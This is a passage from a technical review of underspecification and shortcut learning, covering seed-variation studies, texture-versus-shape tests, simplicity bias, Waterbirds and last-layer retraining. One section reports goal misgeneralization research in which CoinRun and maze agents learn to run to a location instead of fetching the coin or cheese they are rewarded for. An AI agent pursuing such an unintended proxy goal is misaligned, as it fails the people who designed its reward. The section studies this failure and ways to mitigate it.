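D'Amour and colleagues train several models with the same data, network design and settings, changing only the random seed. They confirm that the models score almost the same on held-out data, then run stress tests. In some tests, they measure accuracy separately for subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. In others, they use data from a changed source, such as a new camera, or edit individual inputs and check whether the answers change unexpectedly.

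Any finite test will give slightly different scores to equally good models, so a spread in the stress scores proves little by itself. The researchers therefore check three properties of the spread:

1. Its size. The spread should be large beside the spread in held-out scores, or beside the gaps between different designs of model.
2. Its unpredictability. If the models with the best held-out scores also did best on the stress test, they were never really equal, and an engineer could just pick the top scorer. The check is a Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and near 0 when they are unrelated.
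3. Its system. The models should differ in some consistent way that matters for the application, and not just in scattered errors.

### Image classifiers

The largest set was 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Their accuracy on held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. D'Amour and colleagues then tested them on ImageNet-C, which contains artificially damaged versions of the same held-out photographs, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

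They did the same with 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a much larger network first trained on a far bigger image collection. All 30 started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the randomness of their *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The damage is at its highest setting.

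| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much in accuracy on pixelated photographs as on clean ones. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do well on the damaged photographs. BiT did much better on every test, so pretraining on more data helped, but its copies still varied. On photographs with changed contrast, they varied more than the ResNet-50 copies did.

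The spread on ObjectNet was smaller, only 0.2 points for ResNet-50, but D'Amour and colleagues found it was still larger than they would expect if errors fell on the copies at random (p = 0.002). Despite their similar accuracy, two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures from the same classes. In some of the ObjectNet disagreements, both copies were wrong but gave different answers, since the copies were right only about a quarter of the time.

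### Medical and genetic predictions

The medical experiments used fewer copies and smaller test sets, so their results are less certain. Ten models learned to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Their performance varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Two of the models also had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted risks match the real frequency of disease) for each familiar camera, but quite different calibration for the new one. A clinic that referred every patient above a fixed risk level might therefore refer different numbers of patients depending on the seed.

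Another ten models classified skin conditions. Accuracy within some skin types varied more between copies than overall accuracy did, but accuracy is noisier for skin types with fewer test pictures. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation group size alone would produce. Group size could account for the variation in types II, III and V (p = 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42). Only type IV, with 798 pictures, varied more than expected (p = 0.03). One result at that level among four tests is weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

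The health-record experiment shows more clearly what the models had learned. The task was to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the injury by measuring creatinine in the blood. Most patients have this test in the morning as part of a routine panel, but doctors order extra tests at other hours for patients they are worried about. The hour of a test can therefore indicate a doctor's concern, but it is not a direct measure of kidney function, and the hospital's timetable could change.

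D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent network. Their scores on held-out data ranged from 34.6 to 36.6 out of 100. The researchers then shifted every patient's record to a different time of day, and in a further test also removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models performed worse, and their scores varied more. Of two models that differed only in their seed, one changed its risk estimates far more than the other. Most of the decisions that flipped in one model did not flip at the same point in the other.

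In a preliminary follow-up, a model trained without the time stamp did just as well on held-out data. This is evidence against structural conflict as the cause, since removing the time stamp would then have lowered the held-out score. The models could predict equally well without the time stamp, but nothing in the training procedure required them to ignore it.

The genetic experiment varied the choice of genetic variants used in the model rather than the random seed. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many variants. Many variants are so closely correlated that it is hard to tell from one population's data which of them matters, so geneticists usually group them and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye by choosing different representatives from these groups. The scores all predicted about equally well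 for British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied far more for participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two populations was only 0.135. Choosing variants by a standard rule instead of at random gave slightly better predictions for the British group but no advantage for the non-British group.

### A hundred copies of BERT

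The differences are most striking in language models. In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, then a widely used language model, on MNLI, a standard collection of such sentence pairs. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final classifier and the order of the training examples.

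On held-out pairs, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a test for shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, where guessing would give 50%, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%.

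Other sentences in HANS showed different patterns:

| Sentence type that defeats the word-overlap shortcut | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Added phrase ("the judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive ("the senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 4% | 1% |

A different seed could turn a poor model into a fairly good one on the added phrase, but every copy failed on passives. A test of passives alone would have shown 100 models in near-perfect agreement on the wrong answers.

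McCoy and colleagues think that training can end at many equally good points, and that the starting weights and the order of examples decide which one a copy reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts a later analysis in which Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 copies by whether a path of consistently low error connected their weights. These groups almost matched the division between copies that used grammar and copies that relied on shared words, which supports the idea that the copies fall into distinct kinds.

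D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS experiment with a larger version of BERT and also varied the pretraining seed. They pretrained five models and fine-tuned each 20 times. The HANS scores again varied widely and barely correlated with held-out accuracy (0.07). The scores also depended on the pretraining seed, so fine-tuning on the same task had not erased the differences between the pretrained models.

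They used the same design to study gender stereotypes. In one task, models judged how similar two sentences were. They measured whether a model rated "a woman is walking" closer than "a man is walking" to a sentence about someone in a particular occupation, such as a nurse, and compared the result with the share of women in that occupation. Across 100 models, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and it was only weakly related to a model's accuracy on the similarity task (0.21). In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across entirely different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. A model could evidently do these tasks well without relying heavily on the stereotype.

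### How much of the spread is noise?

A test set is a sample, so some seeds will do well on it by luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that this luck explains nearly all the variation between seeds on ordinary test data. He trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and the best and worst runs differed in accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. To check whether such gaps reflected real differences in quality, he split the test pictures into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

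Jordan also derived a way to separate luck from real differences. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get picture i wrong, and n the number of pictures. If each run's errors were independent, like tosses of differently weighted coins, the variance of its score would be

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

The observed variance minus the variance expected from independent errors, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy between runs. On CIFAR-10, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed figure was 0.149. This implies a standard deviation in true accuracy of about 0.03 points. A thousand networks trained on ImageNet gave almost the same result.

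Under distribution shift, the same thousand networks really did differ:

| Test set | True standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to match the original | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like pictures | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

This helps D'Amour and colleagues' case more than it hurts it, because they needed models that were truly equal on the training distribution, and Jordan shows that ordinary image training produces them. But his results also show that the effect on average accuracy can be modest. Even on sketches, he estimates that it would take about 50 runs to find two that differ by more than one point.

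His formula also limits how much of the variation in the earlier results luck could explain. No term εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) can exceed 1/4, so luck alone cannot produce a standard deviation above 1/(2√n). The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 pictures, so the limit there is 0.22 points. The standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated pictures is more than ten times that. On the swapped sentences in HANS, the standard deviation was 17 points, while luck could produce at most 5 even if the test had only 100 sentences.

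The retinal result is harder to defend because only 287 test pictures came from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set. D'Amour and colleagues found a significantly larger spread between models for the new camera (p = 0.007), but a smaller test set tends to show a larger spread even when the models are equally good. For plain accuracy, the standard error would be at most 3.0 percentage points with 287 pictures and 0.8 with 3,712. They used a different measure, so these limits don't apply directly, but the two calibration curves are probably better evidence than the comparison of spreads.

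Large BERT models are an exception to Jordan's main finding. On a paraphrase recognition task with no distribution shift, he estimated a true standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller BERT and 2.08 for the larger one. Some fine-tuning runs of the larger model perform poorly, and a researcher who did not compare held-out scores could mistake these failures for underspecification.

### When ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

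A larger challenge came from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), in which Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a line. A straight line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models for CIFAR-10 and a later imitation of it, and 98.4% among 162 models for satellite images from later years. These lines appear on a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the accuracy range so that a gain from 98% to 99% takes up more space than a gain from 50% to 51%.

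Where such a line holds, underspecification does little harm to average accuracy. Models lose accuracy under the shift, but models with equal ordinary scores lose about the same amount, so an engineer can use that score to choose the best one.

Miller and colleagues suggest why this happens with a simple model. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of points around its own centre. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the width of the clouds by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

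Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 84% accuracy falls to about 76%, and one with 98% falls to about 92%. The random movement hardly matters when the data have many dimensions, because a random direction has little overlap with the direction that any given classifier uses.

That last step fails if the shift is not random with respect to the classifier. In the tank example, a change in the weather alters the brightness of the pictures, which affects the brightness rule but barely affects the hull rule. So a line is likely when the shift is unrelated to the differences between the models that fit the data, and unlikely when a spurious cue stops predicting the label.

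Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to their own finding. The most important is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer and are tested on images from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Strongly altering the training images at random reduced this variation but did not remove it. The line also fit poorly for CIFAR-10 pictures with added random noise. It explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy there, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures.

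Models with higher ordinary accuracy can even do worse on data unlike their training data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks for Camelyon17, using ten seeds for each network and training for one to ten passes through the data. For almost every network, longer training slightly raised ordinary accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. Results varied greatly with the pretraining seed but little with the retraining seed. Four of five other data sets also showed some inverse correlation.

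Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the inverse pattern because of which models they compared. When they kept only the fully trained models and pooled all ten networks in one plot, the pattern vanished. The points formed a vertical line, with similar ordinary accuracy but widely varying shifted accuracy, which is how underspecification appears. The inverse pattern comes from structural conflict. When it occurs, choosing models by held-out accuracy is worse than uninformative, because it selects those that rely most on the spurious cue.

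Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can turn the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. The broad linear trends in Miller and colleagues' plots are real, but testing is needed to know whether a new application has one.

### Larger and newer language models

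BERT and ResNet-50 are now old and small. Retraining a large language model from scratch is expensive, so the newer seed studies either use small models or repeat only the later stages of training. None of the newer studies described here uses D'Amour and colleagues' full protocol.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly stable, with two outliers among the largest models, both of which had sudden jumps in error during training. Individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it settled at about 0.5. So one seed could replace another with little change in the score but many changes in the answers. These models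 were weak, though, and on several of the tests they did no better than chance, where disagreement shows little about what they learned.

Larger size seems to help models trained with different seeds agree. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far such models diverge in the probabilities they give to the next word. Late in training, larger models came to agree more closely again, while smaller ones never did. Agreement was also less reliable for rare words than for common ones, as one would expect if the data contain less information about rare words.

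Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that training runs can divide into successes and failures with little in between. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others did not. They then took the language model Qwen2.5, randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and retrained it on news text mixed with exam questions. With 10% exam questions, the runs with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups, one of which could not answer in the multiple-choice format. All the runs with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format.

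The addition experiment resembles underspecification, since the longer numbers lie outside the training data. The exam experiment is less relevant, because the failed runs had not learned something that was in their training data. More data or a larger model fixed that, but this doesn't show that either would help when the training data fit several solutions equally well.

Two 2026 studies retrained larger models. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports three runs of Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion parameters, trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems. At the last reported step, the standard deviation of scores across runs was 1.0 points on a common mathematics test. On tests outside mathematics, it ranged from 0.3 points for general knowledge to 2.5 for hard science questions. It was also 2.0 points on a small competition-mathematics test, so scores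 did not vary consistently more on unfamiliar material than on familiar material. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well, and these figures include the test-set noise that Jordan removes.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) shows how easily a single seed can mislead. With one seed, a 7-billion-parameter model seemed to improve steadily as its training set grew, answering fourteen more test items correctly in all, and one of the steps was statistically significant. With three new seeds, the averages for all four training-set sizes fell within one test item of each other. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. These results are a good reason to run several seeds, but they concern ordinary comparisons between training recipes and don't show that equally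 good models have learned different rules.

### What new seeds cannot reveal

Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that the data determine the answer, partly because a small number of runs can easily miss a less common result. If a pipeline returns a different rule in one run out of ten, the chance that every run misses it is 35% with ten runs (0.9¹⁰) and about 0.5% with 50. This is a serious problem for experiments with ten retinal models or three copies of Qwen3.

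Retraining with more seeds cannot reveal a rule that fits the data but that the pipeline never produces. Jordan's work suggests that changing the seed can produce only a narrow range of outcomes. He multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and changed nothing else. After long training, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks trained from different seeds. The seed apparently has no special role in choosing between rules. Almost any disturbance leads training to another outcome in the same range, which depends on the network, the data and the training method.

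Changing choices other than the seed can reveal models that new seeds don't. In the health-record experiment, removing the time stamp produced an equally accurate model that could not rely on the clock, which a new seed could not guarantee. Teney and colleagues trained classifiers to differ from one another, and some were more accurate at the new hospital than those produced by ordinary retraining. D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and other routine settings would uncover many more models with the same held-out score.

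The same limit would affect query by committee. A committee made of the 100 copies of BERT would select many of the swapped sentences in HANS for labeling, but almost none of the passives. A useful query about a passive would require at least one member that had learned what a passive means, and none of the 100 copies had.

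## Experiments that plant two cues in the training data

Planted-cue experiments can reveal ambiguity that retraining misses, because the researcher knows in advance at least two rules that fit the training data. The researcher builds a training set in which two cues both predict the label, trains a network on it, and tests the network on cases where the cues predict different labels. Its answers show which cue it learned to use.

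*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a very small example in which the training pictures always show stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network easily sorted new pictures with the same positions, but it did no better than guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the training pictures. The network could use shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. People expect it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours that rule over the others.

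That paper collected similar failures from vision, language and medicine and gave the research programme its name, shortcut learning. Among all possible rules, it distinguishes those that fit the training examples, the subset that also do well on held-out examples, and the smaller subset that still work on data that differ systematically from the training set. A shortcut does well on the held-out examples but fails on the systematically different data. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which treats a pattern alike wherever it appears, could not have used location in this example. So a network's design can rule out a shortcut, but only if someone has thought of the shortcut first. Animals also learn shortcuts. Researchers once believed that some rats could see the colours of a maze's walls, until they found that the rats were smelling the paint.

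### Texture against shape

The best-known experiment used two cues that already occur together in ordinary training photographs, so nothing had to be planted. A cat in a photograph has both the outline and the fur of a cat, and either cue can identify it. To separate the cues at test time, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*) made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They asked people and four ImageNet networks to classify the pictures into 16 categories. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the shape, out of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

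| Observer | Answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The networks could learn shape. When the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, a ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time. Texture alone is nearly enough to classify ordinary photographs. A network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels included the right label in its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 10% of the repainted ones.

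This case seems to involve structural conflict as well as ambiguity, because texture probably carries real information that shape lacks. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures classified 60% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary network. Part of that gap arises because the first network never saw a normal photograph in training, but the loss of texture information probably contributes too.

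Later researchers have criticised the shape score itself. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that erasing the borrowed texture from the background of the test pictures, leaving it only on the object, raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which the "texture" still contains outlines of the object it came from. Small differences in score between networks therefore mean little, but the difference between 22% and 96% is probably too large for these faults to explain.

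### A digit above a vehicle

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) controlled both cues. Each of their 50,000 training pictures has a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph of a vehicle in the bottom half. A zero always appears above a car and a one above a truck, so a network can use either half to classify the picture.

Shah and colleagues trained four kinds of image network, then randomized one half of each test picture at a time. Randomizing the digits reduced the networks to guessing. Randomizing the vehicles did not affect accuracy, and the distribution of the networks' output scores, which reflect their confidence, stayed essentially the same even when the vehicle contradicted the answer. Shah and colleagues warn that methods that use output scores to detect unfamiliar inputs may fail for this reason. The result bears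 directly on MIRI's second claim, that learners settle open choices without any visible sign.

The vehicles were a slightly worse cue than the digits, since a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. So the researchers also built artificial data in which they could measure a feature's simplicity exactly, by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. A simple feature needs one piece, while a complex feature, whose classes alternate in five or seven bands, needs four or six. Networks trained on the banded features alone reached 100%. But when the data contained one simple feature and 249 banded ones, the networks relied entirely on the simple feature.

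The networks used only the simple feature even when it was the worse predictor. In one data set, it could predict only 95% of the labels, while each seven-band feature could predict all of them. The networks scored about 95% on held-out data.

Shah and colleagues prove a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. After a few training steps, its weights on the simple feature are larger than its weights on a three-band feature by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs. This happens because examples of one class all lie on the same side of the simple feature, so they all push its weights in the same direction. In a banded feature, they lie on both sides, so their pushes partly cancel. By the time the network could use the bands, the simple feature already classifies nearly everything, and little error remains to drive further learning.

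Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that much of this evidence comes from artificial data, which researchers use because features are hard to define in natural images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports the same behavior outside these artificial datasets. On images where texture identifies the class, networks relied on a few coarse patterns of light and dark, although the many finer patterns predicted the label better.

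### Which cue wins

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures of simple symbols whose colour, shape, size and orientation varied together, so any one of these cues gave the label. They then tested the networks on every combination of cues and scored each network separately against each cue. With three classes, a network that always classifies by colour scores 100% on colour and 33.3% on each other cue, because its answer matches that cue's label in a third of the combinations.

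All three network designs relied on colour, scoring close to 100% on that cue. Two scored at chance on the other cues, while the third, a small ResNet, also learned to use size and shape to some extent. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The ranking held across ten random starting points for each design.

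Scimeca and colleagues argue that this happens because many more settings of a network's weights produce a rule based on a simple cue than one based on a complex cue, so training from a random start is much more likely to reach a simple rule. The networks' preferences matched estimates of each cue's complexity, meaning the length of its shortest description.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) uses description length to predict when more data will help. It treats learning as compression, which minimizes the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections it needs. Suppose the sound rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut, and the shortcut fails on 5% of examples. Recording which examples are exceptions takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the sound rule gives a shorter total description after roughly 3,500 examples.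 If the shortcut never fails in training, it needs no corrections, and its total description stays shorter however large the data set grows. The theory also predicts that more data can sometimes do harm, by favoring a complex cue that is unreliable elsewhere. In tests on partly artificial data, networks switched between features in the predicted order.

The preference for simple rules is also one of the main explanations for why networks generalise, so engineers can't simply remove it. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites experiments in which a stronger preference for simple functions improved performance on images, and argues that its role differs from task to task.

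### Why an ensemble would report no doubt

Changing the random seed could greatly change BERT's answers on some kinds of sentence, but it usually has little effect in experiments with planted cues. Nearly every run learns the same rule, even though both cues predict the labels equally well in the training data.

Comparing the predictions of several such runs would not reveal the ambiguity, just as comparing the BERT copies would not have singled out the passive sentences. Ten networks trained on the digits and vehicles would all classify a zero above a truck as a car with high confidence, so nobody would be asked to label the picture. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of independently trained networks also relied only on the simplest feature.

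The agreement isn't universal. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* reports in its appendix on random seeds that a network learned either from a few coarse patterns or from many fine ones. But to find the second rule reliably, a learner needs some pressure away from the first. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, applied such pressure over successive rounds of training. Networks from later rounds held substantially more information about the vehicles than early ones. His attempts to build more varied ensembles of language models gave no significant improvement over ensembles whose members differed only at random.

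### The coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity can affect what an agent pursues. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to pass obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward, but because it is always at the far right, an agent that learns to go right earns as much as one that learns to get the coin.

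In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened consistently across seeds, even though the reward was correctly given for the coin throughout. The researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases like this, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal.

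Such an agent still collects many coins, because they often lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that introduces a diverse-hypothesis agent called ACE, found that an ordinarily trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may do slightly better because it is good at staying alive. An evaluator who looked only at the 59% might conclude that the agent had partly learned to seek the coin.

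When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and more such levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around the corner, and the agent kept using location until the region was quite large.

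They also ran a test in which location gave no help. An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, again favouring colour over shape. Neither choice is really an error, since the training never determined whether the line's colour or its shape mattered.

A further experiment found that two components of one CoinRun agent had learned different wrong rules. The actor chooses the agent's moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it in all 114 trials, leaving the place the critic rated highest. Neither component had learned to seek the coin, so comparing them would not have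 revealed that rule.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

Adding levels with a moved coin requires someone to know that the coin's position matters. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find such levels automatically. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the reward it misses there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

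where V is the expected reward. An adversary searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. An agent that only goes right has no regret when the coin is at the end and a lot when it is elsewhere, so the adversary should end up choosing levels with a moved coin.

Ordinary training can't guarantee this. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels separates the two goals, and training stops once the policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible. A policy with the wrong goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on the separating ones, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop with this policy. Minimax regret training minimizes the highest expected regret on any level instead of maximizing average reward. The best policy has zero regret everywhere, so any policy within ε of this optimum has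 expected regret of at most ε on every level, including all those in deployment.

The experiments used small grid worlds and varied the share of levels that separate the two cues from 0.001% to 10%. When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. Agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%. The strongest adversary, which could edit levels and was given the exact value of the best possible reward, worked well at every share above zero in all three environments. That value is rarely available. In a harder game with keys and chests, the same adversary had to estimate it from experience. The estimates were biased, and the agent did worse than under ordinary training.

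The adversary does part of what MIRI wanted, because it finds cases where the two goals call for different behavior. No one has to label these cases, since the reward function already gives the right answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption, and also that it must be possible to train in such levels. If the adversary can't find or create any level that separates the two goals, the agent keeps the wrong one. Someone also still has to decide what the reward should be when the coin moves, if the designers haven't.

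### Waterbirds and the last layer of the network

Real data often contain a few examples that break the shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds to study that situation. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of land or water:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
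| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule based on the background gets 95% of these training pictures right. It gets the other 240 wrong, so the data slightly favour a rule based on the bird.

An ordinary ResNet-50 fitted every training picture and averaged 97.3% accuracy on held-out pictures. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, was 60.0%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training distribution, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

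Sagawa and colleagues responded with *group DRO*, which trains a network to reduce its error on whichever group currently has the highest error. When both methods were stopped early, group DRO reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 6.7% for ordinary training. Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture, so someone must identify the background as a problem before training starts.

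A network can have poor worst-group accuracy and still have learned a lot about birds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the standard test, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. That was almost as good as the 95.5% of a network trained on birds alone.

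The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. On Waterbirds, the score for a picture is roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. When the two conflict, the larger one determines the prediction, and ordinary training gives the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the earlier layers and replaced the last one with a new layer fitted on a small set in which all the groups were the same size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% they list for group DRO, though average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On a set of celebrity faces where hair colour was correlated with gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

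So at least some of the ambiguity lies in how a network weights the features it has, and a learner might get its second hypothesis from a network it has already trained. But the Waterbirds networks had first trained on ImageNet, which may have supplied the bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on digits placed above other pictures. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, worst-group accuracy was 0%, but a new last layer could still identify the bottom picture accurately if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. For vehicles, which Shah and colleagues had paired with digits, it could not do so reliably unless at least 1% of the training pictures broke the correlation. In tests of texture and shape, a new last layer raised a ResNet-50's shape score only from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% from training the whole network on repainted pictures.

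Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) questioned how completely the method removes a shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, they applied it to skin photographs in which coloured patches appeared next to nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign lesions without one fell from 94% to 78%. The new layer kept some features that responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present. Reweighting the last layer cannot separate two cues that are mixed in a single feature. The evidence that these features mix the cues comes from activation maps, which Le and colleagues admit may be inaccurate.

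*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority groups between training and testing. On coloured digits, last-layer retraining lost much of its benefit, but it remains a strong baseline on the standard test. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists it at 92.3% on Waterbirds, against 91.6% for group DRO.

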